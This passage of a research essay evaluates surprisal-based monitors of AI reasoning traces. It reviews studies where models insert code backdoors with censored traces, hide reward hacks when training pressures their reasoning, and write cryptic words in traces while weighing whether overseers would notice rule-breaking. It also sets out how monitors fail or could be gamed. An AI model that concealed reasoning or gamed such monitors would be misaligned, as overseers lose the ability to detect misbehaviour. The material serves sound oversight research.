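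### Did the detectors respond to the gaps?

The random deletions are fairly clean evidence that gaps raise perplexity, because the thinned and original traces came from the same model and problems and differed only in the deletions.

The censored traces are harder to interpret. Cutting out the backdoor passages made the traces more predictable by both measures, though still less predictable than honest traces. If missing steps were the main cause of surprise, the cuts should have had the opposite effect. The cuts also changed the yes/no monitor's flag rate by only two percentage points, so whatever led it to flag these traces was mostly present beforehand.

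The remaining difference from honest traces has at least three possible explanations. The cuts may have left noticeable gaps, as the researchers intended. Claude may have missed some of the discussion of the backdoor. Or the rest of the trace may have differed because Claude was solving two problems at once, for example by adding a special case to the code that the stated task did not require. Ivanova and colleagues discuss the first two explanations. They do not see leftover mentions as a serious flaw, because the first models to suppress such reasoning may also do so imperfectly. That makes the censored traces a fair test of sloppy concealment, but it leaves open whether detection would still reach 0.925 if the concealment were careful.

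A better control would remove an equal amount of unrelated text from the backdoor traces. If this made the traces just as hard to distinguish from honest ones, the difficulty would not be due to the missing backdoor passages in particular. Researchers could also remove about a quarter of each honest trace, in passages of similar length, and check whether the detectors still separated the two sets.

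The choice of judge is another problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the traces, identified the ones with a backdoor, censored them, and then judged the predictor's guesses with access to the finished trace. Some of the success of sentence prediction may therefore come from Claude's own reading of the trace. The yes/no baseline can't rule this out because it used a much weaker model. Ivanova and colleagues preferred QwQ-32B for the baseline but found it too expensive. Asking Claude the same yes/no question would have shown how much the small predictor added.

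### Deleted text and omitted reasoning

A commenter on the post by Ivanova and colleagues doubted that deleting reasoning from a trace realistically simulates a model deliberately leaving it out. The commenter expected real cases to be harder to detect, since a model that can avoid mentioning something can probably also keep the remaining text logical.

The way models generate text supports this objection. When Claude wrote the sentence after a deleted passage, the passage was still in its context, so the sentence may contain a phrase such as "that condition" that refers to nothing after the deletion. A target that omits a step itself writes each token as a continuation of the visible trace, so it is less likely to produce such dangling references. The size of the deletions also exaggerates the problem, because the censored traces had lost a quarter of their text on average, whereas a model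 might need to leave out only one sentence.

The commenter suggested a more realistic test. Researchers could choose a task that requires some reasoning but that the model can do in a single pass through the network. They could then give the model a reason to conceal that reasoning, such as the reasoning being biased, or tell it to conceal it. Ivanova and colleagues propose similar tests, such as forbidding the target to mention the backdoor or limiting the length of its trace so that it has to drop steps.

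The same commenter asked whether some thinned traces had lost no lines, which would make the detectors look worse than they were. If each line has a 20 per cent chance of being removed, a five-line trace has a 33 per cent chance of remaining intact, and a 20-line trace has a 1 per cent chance. The effect would matter only if many traces were very short.

None of the datasets contained steganography, where the target encodes information in its choice of words. The AUC of 0.925 measures how well sentence prediction detects deletions, so it doesn't show whether the method would detect steganography. The method might even do worse than perplexity, because the judge ignores differences in wording that don't change the meaning, and those differences could carry the hidden message.

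### How far the result extends

The researchers chose thresholds after seeing the results. This affects the perfect separation of backdoor traces from thinned ones, but not the AUC of 0.925, which covers all thresholds. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, zero false alarms among at most 315 unaltered backdoor traces would be consistent with an actual false positive rate of nearly 1 per cent. At the earlier base rate of one in 10,000, a detector with that false positive rate would produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

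The experiment also used only one target, one predictor and one kind of task, with all the code in a single file. An agent with tools and access to many files could spread a backdoor across changes that each look harmless, or keep part of its plan in long-term memory. Both models date from early 2025, and current targets are far more capable. The method needs a natural-language trace, so it could not check a model that did most of its reasoning in internal vectors and produced a tidy English explanation afterwards.

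For these reasons, Ivanova and colleagues advise against adopting either detector as it stands. They suggest developing perplexity as a low-compute first check on every trace, with sentence prediction or human review for the traces it flags. But if perplexity barely distinguishes censored traces from honest ones, as their own evidence indicates, many of the worst cases will never reach the more accurate check. Running sentence prediction on a random sample of unflagged traces would at least help estimate how many of these cases the first check missed.

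Companies that use speculative decoding, in which a small "drafter" model proposes tokens and the large "target" model checks them, could measure perplexity with almost no extra compute. The drafter already computes probabilities as the target writes, so a monitor could reuse them. However, developers often train a drafter to imitate the target, which would make it a poor predictor for this purpose because it would assign high probability to any patterns it had learned that the target uses to conceal reasoning.

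### A harder benchmark for reading traces

A detector tested on only one type of problem may have learned something specific to that type. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built a 2026 benchmark to expose this weakness. Its nine tasks require information about a model that is hard to get by reading the model's trace. They compared eight detectors, testing most of them both on data like their training examples and on data from an unfamiliar domain. They did not include a second model's surprisal, so the benchmark is only indirectly relevant to the QwQ-32B study.

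Four of the eight were versions of GPT-5.2 that read the trace, with or without labelled examples, and gave either a yes/no answer or a confidence score. Three were probes, small classifiers trained on the target's internal activations. The last was a classifier based on word statistics that gave more weight to words common in one trace but rare in others.

For seven of the tasks, the main measure was the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. Randomly flagging half the cases scores 0.25, and flagging every case scores zero. On average, all the probes and the word statistics did slightly better than the GPT-5.2 monitors on unfamiliar data, but seven tasks are too few to establish a general ranking.

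The probes and the GPT-5.2 monitors differed most when predicting, from part of a Qwen3-32B trace, whether the model would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers established the right answer by running the model 50 times from the same point and keeping cases where at least 45 runs agreed. They also balanced the lengths of the traces, since longer ones are more likely to be near the end. Every type of probe had an AUC above 0.90 after training on a different domain, while the monitors did worse than guessing. One version of the monitor predicted that the reasoning would stop in every case, although this was correct in only half of them.

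Another task, closer to the problem of omitted reasoning, told Qwen3-32B in the prompt that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. The detectors had to decide whether the hint had led the model to that answer. The researchers found the questions on which the hint mattered by comparing 50 answers given with the hint to 50 given without it. The hinted answer was always correct. When the researchers allowed wrong hints, the monitors could reach an AUC above 0.96, in many cases just by checking whether the model's answer was correct.

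GPT-5.2 without examples scored 0.77 on familiar types of question but 0.46 on unfamiliar questions about everyday physical tasks. The score for word statistics fell from 0.65 to 0.40. A probe that examined activations across the whole trace did best on those unfamiliar questions, scoring 0.67. A text-based detector can therefore score well on familiar subjects but poorly on new ones. Ivanova, Wong and colleagues had no comparable test for sentence prediction.

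Some of the detectors' failures came from their thresholds. In a task about whether a model would give in to a user's stated opinion, the detectors did well on moral dilemmas, but most fell to about chance on sarcasm. Their AUCs held up better, so they could still rank the traces to some extent, but the threshold chosen on moral dilemmas no longer worked. A surprisal monitor is likely to have the same problem.

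The same task shows how a score based on probabilities can succeed for the wrong reason. The researchers interrupted the target after each sentence, added "So, the answer is:" and measured the entropy of its probabilities for the possible answers. Entropy alone detected when the model had given in to the user's opinion with an AUC of 0.83, about as good as the best detectors. The researchers treat it as a shortcut because models are easier to sway when they are unsure. The entropy may therefore reflect only the model's uncertainty, and not whether the user's opinion changed the answer in a particular case.

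### Anomalies in a model's activations

An overseer with access to the target's internals could look for anomalies there instead of in the text. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models they had trained to behave differently depending on a name in the prompt. The models were trained to answer correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names in Alice's group, and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it contained one of 16 names in Bob's group. The detectors learned only from trusted examples of correct answering, and then had to tell when the model was using the faulty rule.

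One of the main detectors measured how far a prompt's activations were from the average trusted activations. It adjusted this distance for how much the trusted activations varied in each direction, much as the z-score in the previous section adjusts surprisal. The trusted examples were the easiest quarter of the questions and used four of the names. The test examples came from the hardest quarter and used different names, so even normal test examples differed somewhat from the trusted ones.

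On arithmetic, the average AUC for each type of problem was between 0.86 and 0.97, and some detectors reached 1.00. Results on other subjects depended on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages on five other subjects were between 0.42 and 0.53, which is close to guessing. On three of those subjects, Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, which explains the low scores. But it had learned to do so on the other two, city populations and text sentiment, and detection still failed. Mistral 7B, the less capable of the two models, was easier to monitor overall, with an average AUC of 0.91 on city populations.

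An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection became much worse on many datasets. The original detectors had probably been responding to an unfamiliar name in the prompt rather than to the faulty reasoning. The censored backdoor traces carry a similar risk, because leftover signs of the second task could explain the detection.

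Detectors that use the target's activations therefore still need a good reference distribution. These models also followed simple faulty rules rather than deliberately concealing anything, so the results do not show how such detectors would perform on a model that was. Johnston and colleagues conclude that activation-based detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses would need better methods and more realistic tests.

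### Using the score as a training penalty

Kokotajlo originally proposed using the predictor during training, and a reliable detector would make that tempting. A developer could subtract a multiple of the trace's surprisal from the target's reward. This would train the target to write out any step that makes the following text easier to predict.

In the earlier example of 17 boxes at $24 each, suppose "408" has a surprisal of 8 bits when no working is shown. If writing "340 + 68" adds 6 bits and lowers the surprisal of "408" to 0.1 bits, the total falls from 8 bits to 6.1, so the penalty favours showing the step. But if the working adds 9 bits because the target uses an unfamiliar method, the total is lower without it, and the penalty would encourage the omission it was meant to prevent.

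Penalizing the mean instead of the total creates a different loophole, because the target can raise its reward by adding predictable filler. Suppose a trace has 90 ordinary tokens at 1 bit each and ten difficult ones at 6 bits each, for a mean of 1.5 bits. Adding 100 filler tokens at 0.2 bits each reduces the mean to 0.85 bits without making the explanation any clearer.

Ivanova and colleagues warn that this kind of training could teach models to pretend to reason continuously. A target might write post-hoc rationalizations that the predictor can easily anticipate. The score would improve while the trace became less informative, so a low score would no longer be much evidence of honest reasoning.

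The results also suggest that penalising perplexity in training could push the target towards concealment instead of honesty if the backdoor earned a large reward. Average perplexity was highest for traces that discussed the backdoor openly, lower for censored traces and lowest for honest ones. The penalty would therefore favour honest behaviour, but a target that was going to insert the backdoor anyway could reduce its penalty by leaving the backdoor out of the trace.

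Google reported a related effect in October 2026. It examined a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, and measured how often the model mentioned its reward hacks, which are ways of getting a good score without doing the task as intended. The run did not contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the findings from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

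During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the traces, while features typical of hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who looked only at the traces might therefore have concluded that the model was hacking less.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 hacks at the start, unmentioned hacks would have increased from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on those mentions would have missed about four times as many hacks by the end as at the start.

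Google also examined a comparable run in which the process that assigned the reward no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning made those mentions disappear in the other run, although comparing two runs cannot rule out other causes.

The pressure in Google's run discouraged the model from mentioning its hacks, whereas Kokotajlo's proposal would penalize text that is hard to predict. A surprisal penalty might discourage some omissions, because a missing step can make the next one more surprising. But both pressures act directly on the trace, and neither requires the target to stop misbehaving. The outcome probably depends on whether the target can produce a convincing trace more easily than it can change its behaviour. Some models already have considerable control over what they write. Cheng reports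 that in October 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro still had the highest score of any model on CoTControl, which measures this ability.

In 2025, OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong optimization pressure on the reasoning traces of their most capable models. Its researchers had found that training a model not to think about reward hacking could improve results at first, but did not eliminate all misbehaviour and could lead the model to hide its intent. Under the recommendation, a separate model could still summarize or clean up a trace before users see it, so the original can remain unrestricted. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi argues for a stricter rule, because even a very small amount of optimization pressure on the traces may be too much.

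For the same reason, a developer who wants to use surprisal as a detector would have to keep it out of the reward. A second predictor, used only for testing, might reveal some of the target's attempts to lower its surprisal under the first. But two predictors trained on similar text tend to assign high probability to the same sentences, so a target that learned to lower its surprisal under the first could also lower it under the second without encountering it.

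A policy is also not enough to keep the reward separate from the trace. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8 per cent of training episodes, at least the second such accident at the company. A surprisal score could also enter the reward accidentally if a general-purpose grader had access to it.

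## Why honest reasoning also surprises small models

If developers keep surprisal out of the reward and score only the final answer, training doesn't encourage the target to game the monitor, but it doesn't keep the target's reasoning in ordinary English either. The wording can then drift away from the kind of text the small model was trained on, even when the target hides nothing. This drift is probably the main source of false alarms for a surprisal monitor.

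People who use AI agents already know the mild form of drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example of "Claudish", a nickname for the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge. A reader can work that out, but a predictor that has seen little of this jargon would probably give "owner-gated" a high surprisal.

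### Two directions of divergence

Sullivan and Koller define drift as the KL divergence KL(L‖P), averaged over prompts, where L is the distribution of traces and answers in human language for a given prompt and P is the target's distribution. Nobody can compute L, so the definition can be used in proofs but not to measure drift.

A predictor's surprisal depends on the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(P‖L). If the predictor matched human language perfectly, its mean surprisal on the target's text would be the target's entropy plus this divergence. KL(P‖L) is large when the target writes things that people rarely write, whereas KL(L‖P) is large when the target no longer writes things that people often write.

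A surprisal monitor can miss a large drift and flag a smaller one. Suppose people use two phrases equally often, and the target uses the first 99.9 per cent of the time. Drift is then 3.98 bits, but each phrase has a surprisal of 1 bit under L, so the target's text has the same mean surprisal as human text. Now suppose people use the first phrase 99.9 per cent of the time, and the target uses both equally often. Drift is only 0.99 bits, but mean surprisal rises from 0.01 bits for human text to 4.98 bits for the target's.

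### What the theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller compare two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce complete worked solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it receives only problems and a reward for each correct final answer. Their proofs treat a training run as a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. From one checkpoint to the next, the model's average surprisal on the worked solutions never rises under supervised fine-tuning, and its expected reward never falls under RLVR.

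The first theorem is that RLVR puts no upper limit on drift. The proof uses a mixture of the starting model and a second model that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, then gives the right answer. As the second model gets more weight, the reward never drops below its starting level, because that model always answers correctly. At the same time, the probability of every other trace approaches zero, so drift grows without limit. The proof shows that the reward would not prevent this drift, but not that real training produces it.

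The second theorem shows that drift under supervised fine-tuning does have a finite limit, because the worked solutions are a fixed distance from human language and training cannot make the model fit them worse than it did at the start. But the limit may be too high to matter in practice. It depends on the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the training data. If each token of a 300-token text were twice as probable in human language as in the training data, the ratio would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Sullivan and Koller also point out that a given supervised run can drift further than a given RLVR run.

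The third theorem is that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. A model with the maximum reward always gives the most likely correct answer. People sometimes make mistakes, so wrong answers have some probability in human language, and a model that assigns them none has infinite drift. Mixing a little of the maximum-reward model into the best model within a cap would raise its reward. The mixture must therefore exceed the cap, because no model within the cap has a higher reward than the best one.

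A model can drift in Sullivan and Koller's sense while its traces remain perfectly clear. Their theorem therefore does not establish their conclusion that developers may be unable to make traces easier to monitor without harming performance on the hardest tasks. Suppose 90 per cent of human solutions to a problem are correct, and the target writes solutions in the same human style but makes fewer mistakes. Drift is 0.21 bits if 99 per cent of its solutions are correct, 0.86 bits at 99.99 per cent, and infinite at 100 per cent. An overseer could read the perfect solutions at least as easily as the human ones. They would hardly surprise a predictor of human language, since KL(P‖L) is only 0.15 bits for the whole solution.

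Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a model kept writing human-like traces on a problem that people usually get wrong, it would have to give correct answers after faulty reasoning, so its words would no longer mean what they appear to mean. But the model could instead write a correct solution in plain English. Such a solution would be rare in human writing only because few people could find it.

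There is some evidence of a real trade-off. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that switched between English and Chinese in its traces. A penalty for switching made the traces more readable but reduced performance. However, the switching may not be drift, since bilingual people also switch languages. We also can't tell from the theorem how much a given cap would reduce reward.

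### An experiment with school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller compared the two kinds of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used three small base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length, and did five runs of RLVR and five of supervised fine-tuning on each.

They could not measure drift directly, so they measured how well other models could follow the traces. Three small instruction-trained models read the first 0 to 90 per cent of each trace, without seeing the problem, and guessed the answer it was leading to. A guess counted as right if it matched the target model's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

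The last two columns of the table give the area between the legibility curves for the two kinds of training. A negative number means the RLVR traces were harder to follow. "Matched" means the checkpoints being compared had similar accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After supervised training | Legibility difference, best checkpoints | Legibility difference, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
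| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Llama and Gemma drifted, but Qwen did not. Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to how new the task was to each model. Before training, the models tended to answer a problem and then invent more problems, so the accuracy in the second column also counts correct first answers. By that measure, Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to find new ways to solve the problems, and their language seems to have changed as they did.

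This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from three models that differ in more than their familiarity with the task. The supervised models also had an advantage in legibility because they learned from GSM8K's written solutions, which may reach an answer in a more regular way. Matching the models' accuracy does not remove that advantage. The experiment did not test the third theorem, since none of the runs capped drift.

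It also did not measure surprisal, which can differ from legibility. A reader can reach the answer from a trace full of odd words, while a trace in ordinary language can make no progress toward the answer until its last line. Measuring surprisal on the same traces with the same three readers would show how closely it agrees with legibility.

Sullivan and Koller repeated the test with readers from the other four runs of the same model and training method. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR models followed one another's traces less well than the supervised models did, with differences of −0.17 and −0.09. For Qwen, the difference was +0.56 in favour of RLVR. Each Llama and Gemma run had apparently developed its own habits, so an overseer cannot assume that a close relative of the target, trained on the same problems, will show little surprise at the target's language.

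### When training makes traces more predictable

Reinforcement learning can also lower surprisal. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) studied models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters during RLVR on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The original model's perplexity on later checkpoints' outputs fell as training went on, so an overseer using the original model as a predictor would have found the traces less and less surprising.

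This happens because the model learns from answers it has sampled itself. Suppose it solves a problem by a common method in 60 per cent of its attempts and by a rare method in 1 per cent. In 100 attempts, training rewards the common method about 60 times and the rare one about once, so the model comes to use the common method even more often. If a correct method is so rare that it never appears among the sampled attempts, training never rewards it.

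Many developers also add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, give the distribution that such training converges to:

trained probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Every correct output gets the same multiplier, so if a plainly worded solution was 100 times as likely as a strange one before training, it remains 100 times as likely afterwards. Strange wording becomes more common relative to plain wording only if it leads to the right answer more often.

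The penalty is the KL divergence from the trained model to the reference model, which equals the mean surprisal under the reference model minus the trained model's entropy. A developer who uses it is therefore already training the model to lower its surprisal under the reference model. This makes the reference model a poor monitor, because any predictor becomes less informative once its score enters the reward.

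The findings of Nguyen and colleagues are compatible with growing drift in Sullivan and Koller's sense. As the trained model's outputs became more probable under the original model, the original model's outputs became less probable under the trained one. Drift from the original model rose while surprisal under it fell, because the trained model had concentrated on a few common ways of writing and abandoned others, as in the earlier example of the two equally common phrases.

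Which pattern to expect probably depends on the task. If a model can already solve a problem some of the time, training mostly selects the successful approach it was already most likely to use, and surprisal tends to fall. If the model has to discover something new, its language can change more. The penalty may also matter. Sullivan and Koller trained their models with DAPO, which Lee and colleagues list among the methods that drop the penalty, though Qwen did not drift under DAPO either. If this account is right, false alarms from drift will be most common when developers are training a model to do new things, which is also when an overseer has the fewest trusted traces for comparison.

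Updating the reference distribution would reduce these false alarms, but the monitor would then miss slow movement towards encoded reasoning. Suppose mean surprisal rises by 0.05 bits with each new checkpoint, and the monitor raises an alarm when a trace is more than 0.1 bits above the reference. With a reference fixed at the first version, the average honest trace sets off the alarm after three updates. If the overseer replaces the reference each time, the average trace never sets it off, even after ten updates have raised surprisal by 0.5 bits. An overseer could keep both references and have people read a sample of traces whenever surprisal has changed a lot from the fixed one.

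### A model's own style is not always the least surprising

As mentioned earlier, five of seven models gave their own reasoning higher perplexity than other models' reasoning. This comparison used 120 programming problems from Codeforces. The seven open-weight models were GLM-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inkling, Kimi-K2.6, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Kimi-K3. Each model received the problem in its usual format, followed by a reasoning trace in the place where its own reasoning would go.

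The two exceptions were Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K2.7-Code. Entropy can produce the pattern in the other five. Suppose a model's own writing has an entropy of 1.2 bits per token, and another model's more uniform writing has an entropy of 0.6 bits. If the first model's errors in predicting the second add 0.3 bits, the second model's text has a mean surprisal of 0.9 bits. That is less than the 1.2 bits for the first model's own text, even though the first model makes no such errors on its own text.

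A trace's perplexity therefore does not show whether it is written in the scoring model's own style. If a target model switched to terse, uniform shorthand, its traces might even have lower perplexity under some predictors than before.

The perplexity numbers in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* are also uncertain. The researchers ran the models through several hosting companies and could not control for differences in setup, which may have affected perplexity substantially. They also call perplexity a coarse measure and do not treat it as proof that two models are similar.

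A predictor's size may matter less than its familiarity with the target's style. In *Landscape of Thoughts* (2025), Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters scored the same traces, which the largest model had written for algebra questions. Perplexity ranged only from 1.4 to 2.0. The paper calls this range narrow, and it may be for comparing models, but it is wide for a monitor. It equals about half a bit per token, nearly twice the 0.26-bit difference between honest and backdoor traces in the QwQ-32B experiment. The four models also belong to one family, so the result does not show how well a small model would predict traces from an unrelated target.

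### Odd words in o3's traces

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is well known for its unusual vocabulary. The Decoder reported that words such as "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared in its traces far more often than in general web text. Some of the unusual words had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" and "cunning" seemed to go with rule-breaking. "Illusions" and "overshadow" shifted in meaning and appeared in cryptic phrases such as "disclaim illusions".

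Strange phrases can appear in text that is otherwise mostly clear. OpenAI published examples from a checkpoint late in capabilities-focused reinforcement learning. In one, the model has been told not to write code and considers whether anyone would notice if it did. It writes that they "can inspect vantage of conversation", which a reader can roughly understand from the context. A trace in *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* includes "But overshadow parted illusions" in the middle of a fairly clear argument about whether a test can distinguish deliberate failure from incompetence. That phrase could be a private term, filler or noise.

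Words that the target model uses far more often than the small model predicts would get high surprise scores, at least at first. If a word is 1,000 times as common in the target's traces as the small model predicts, its surprise is about 10 bits higher than it would be under a predictor that matches the target's word frequencies. One such word in a trace of 1,000 tokens raises the mean surprise by only 0.01 bits, but it could set off an alarm based on the maximum. Ten of them would raise the mean by 0.1 bits if each were equally surprising, but later uses would probably add less because the earlier ones are in the small model's context.

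None of this shows that the word "illusions" carries hidden reasoning. Lee and colleagues note that surprisal responds mainly to rare wording and unusual numerical expressions, and that it can be high even when the reasoning is unchanged. An ordinary monitor could find the most worrying content in the traces above just by reading them. The bigger problem with the odd vocabulary is that an overseer who does not know what "illusions" means may misjudge the sentence that contains it.

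Fine-tuning the predictor on trusted traces from the target would teach it this vocabulary and remove many false alarms. It would also make the predictor less likely to react if the target later used one of these words in a new, concealed way.

### Illegible traces and a disputed experiment

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose reported passages that were not just oddly worded but apparently nonsensical. Sullivan and Koller write that removing these passages from the traces considerably reduced the models' performance, and they take this as evidence that the models could use text that people could not read.

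The removal test is limited because cutting any long passage from a trace may harm the answer. The remaining text no longer fits together, and readable fragments disappear along with the nonsense. Removing equally long legible passages from the same traces would give a useful comparison, as would replacing each illegible passage with a clear statement of the same step, where the step can be worked out.

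A larger dispute concerns how the nonsense arose. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated Jose's test of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 using a different hosting company. In both tests, the model attempted 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored how illegible the traces were. The average score fell from 4.30 with the original host, Targon, to 2.28 with the new one, Novita. About 20 per cent of the original traces scored 7 or higher, while none of the new ones scored above 5.

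The share of incorrect answers also fell, from 40.3 to 28.8 per cent overall and from 78 to 48 per cent on questions where the original traces had an average illegibility of at least 7. Both hosts apparently used a version of the model compressed to the same numerical precision, so the post attributes the nonsense to a fault in how Targon ran the model. The author had no official DeepSeek service to compare against, but Novita's better answers would be hard to explain if its set-up were the faulty one.

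Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that the original results did not support some of the paper's claims. Jose still defended the narrower finding that illegible text is somewhat useful to models. Such text could help a model reach an answer, but less than clear reasoning would have. In another of Jose's tests, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility had little overall correlation with correctness, although many individual questions showed a correlation, positive on some and negative on others.

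The removal test measures whether a model does worse without the illegible passages, while the rerun measures whether it does better when it writes legibly. Both could be true. The rerun's author suspects that the nonsense from Targon was of little use even compared with stopping early, but did not test this.

The dispute shows that a badly configured server can also cause high surprisal scores, by turning honest reasoning into gibberish. A predictor would give this gibberish a high score, as it would encoded reasoning. Reference traces should therefore come from the same hosting set-up as the traces under review. If surprisal suddenly rises across all of a target's traces, it may be worth checking the server before suspecting the model.

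### Surprisal compared with legibility ratings

An overseer could ask a language model to judge whether a trace makes sense instead of measuring how predictable it is. Emmons and colleagues used a legibility scale from 0, for gibberish or text in a different language from the prompt, to 4, for a trace easy to follow throughout. To test the judge, they damaged clear traces by encoding them, rewriting them in a fictional language or replacing words with nonsense. Ratings fell from nearly 100 per cent of the maximum to between 0 and 50 per cent.

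The real traces from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 99.2 per cent, which fits the view that the model's nonsense in Jose's study came from the server. But restricting the sample to correct answers would have excluded many of the worst traces.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests ways of altering traces so that competitors cannot easily train their own models on them. It uses Llama 3.1 8B to measure the perplexity of 150 mathematics traces, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to rate their coherence, naturalness and readability from 1 to 5. The results show how far the two measures can disagree. The mean surprisal in the table is calculated from the perplexity.

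| Traces | Perplexity | Mean surprisal | Judge's overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.33 | 1.22 bits | 4.01 |
| Rewritten by the paper's own method | 3.79 | 1.92 bits | 3.83 |
| Altered by ADS, an existing method | 2.31 | 1.21 bits | 2.71 |
| Altered by DOGe, another existing method | 1.42 | 0.51 bits | 2.40 |

The paper's own method made the traces more formal. This raised surprise by 0.70 bits per token, although the judge's scores for the traces barely fell. That is well over twice the 0.26 bits that separated honest traces from backdoor traces for QwQ-32B. The predictors and tasks were different, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that a harmless change of style can outweigh the signal an overseer is looking for.

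The other two methods, ADS and DOGe, produced long runs of repeated phrases, which are easy to predict but unpleasant to read. Perplexity stayed level for ADS and fell sharply for DOGe, while the judge gave both lower scores. A monitor that flagged only high surprisal would have missed these two sets of traces, the worst of the three, and flagged the readable one.

Judges also make mistakes. Jose received feedback that the grader in the 2025 study had given some traces high illegibility scores when they were merely hard to follow. The language rule in Emmons and colleagues' scale would give a trace written entirely in Chinese a score of 0 if the prompt was in English, even if the reasoning was clear. A predictor trained on both languages might assign high surprisal only to the switch. A judge also reads for meaning, so it could miss small oddities of wording that would raise surprisal.

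Measures of surprisal and legibility fail in different ways, so an overseer can learn something from using both. If a trace has high surprisal but reads clearly, a likely cause is unfamiliar wording or a difficult subject, though clumsy steganography could look the same. Low surprisal with poor legibility suggests repetition. A trace that is both surprising and illegible could contain encoded reasoning, severe drift or the output of a faulty server. Running the same problem on a different server is an easy way to check for a fault.

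## When the small model lacks the relevant concepts

An honest trace in clear, conventional language can still get a high surprise score if the small model has learned too little about the trace's subject. For example, a model that has seen almost no graduate mathematics assigns low probabilities to the words and symbols in a topology proof. Lack of knowledge can also lower a score, because a model that cannot tell a false claim from a true one may give the false claim just as high a probability.

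### Noise in unfamiliar subjects

Suppose a predictor was trained on plenty of school algebra, and its 25-token windows on honest algebra traces average 1.2 bits per token, with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits. A window of private code that averages 5 bits is nearly 13 standard deviations above the mean. Now suppose the same predictor scores proofs in a branch of mathematics that was rare in its training data, where honest windows average 4 bits with a standard deviation of 1.2. The 5-bit window is less than one standard deviation above that mean, and about a fifth of honest windows would score higher if the scores were normally distributed. A separate reference distribution for that branch would stop the monitor from flagging every proof, but it would not make private code easier to distinguish from honest proofs. Subtracting the expected surprisal would not help either, because that correction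 fails when the predictor's probabilities are nearly flat or confidently wrong.

Omitted steps are even harder to detect, because the predictor must be able to follow the missing step when it is written out but unable to do it on its own. In the earlier example of 17 boxes at $24 each, writing out "340 + 68" makes the answer easier to predict only for a model that can add. The table gives invented probabilities for the token "408".

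| Predictor | Probability with working | Probability without working | Extra surprisal when the target omits the working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can neither add nor multiply these numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 bits |
| Can add them but not multiply them in one step | 0.90 | 0.01 | 6.5 bits |
| Can multiply them in one step | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.06 bits |

Only the second predictor can be used to detect the omission. On harder problems, it would be in the first row, and a stronger model might move from the third row to the second. A given predictor is therefore useful only for problems within a certain range of difficulty.

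A small model's lack of the relevant concepts might occasionally help detection. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the backdoor traces may have been surprising to QwQ-32B because smaller models almost always fail at scheming. They also offer the simpler explanation that the predictor received only the harmless programming task, not the instruction to add a backdoor.

### False steps in familiar wording

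Suppose a target writes "this series converges" about a series that diverges. A predictor that can work out the answer might give "converges" a probability of 0.05, for a surprisal of 4.3 bits. One that cannot might give it 0.6, for a surprisal of 0.7 bits, because the word often follows "this series". If the second predictor gave "diverges" the remaining 0.4, the true statement would have a higher surprisal than the false one, at 1.3 bits. An evasive phrase such as "the other cases are similar" may have low surprisal even under a knowledgeable predictor, because it is common in honest proofs.

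*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested how well one model's perplexity on another model's answer predicts that the answer is wrong. In one example, a Llama model incorrectly gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and a Qwen model assigned that token a low probability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, perplexity had a mean AUC of 0.73 for detecting wrong answers, compared with about 0.6 for the answering model's own uncertainty. On GSM8K, where the answers included a chain of thought, perplexity reached only 0.62.

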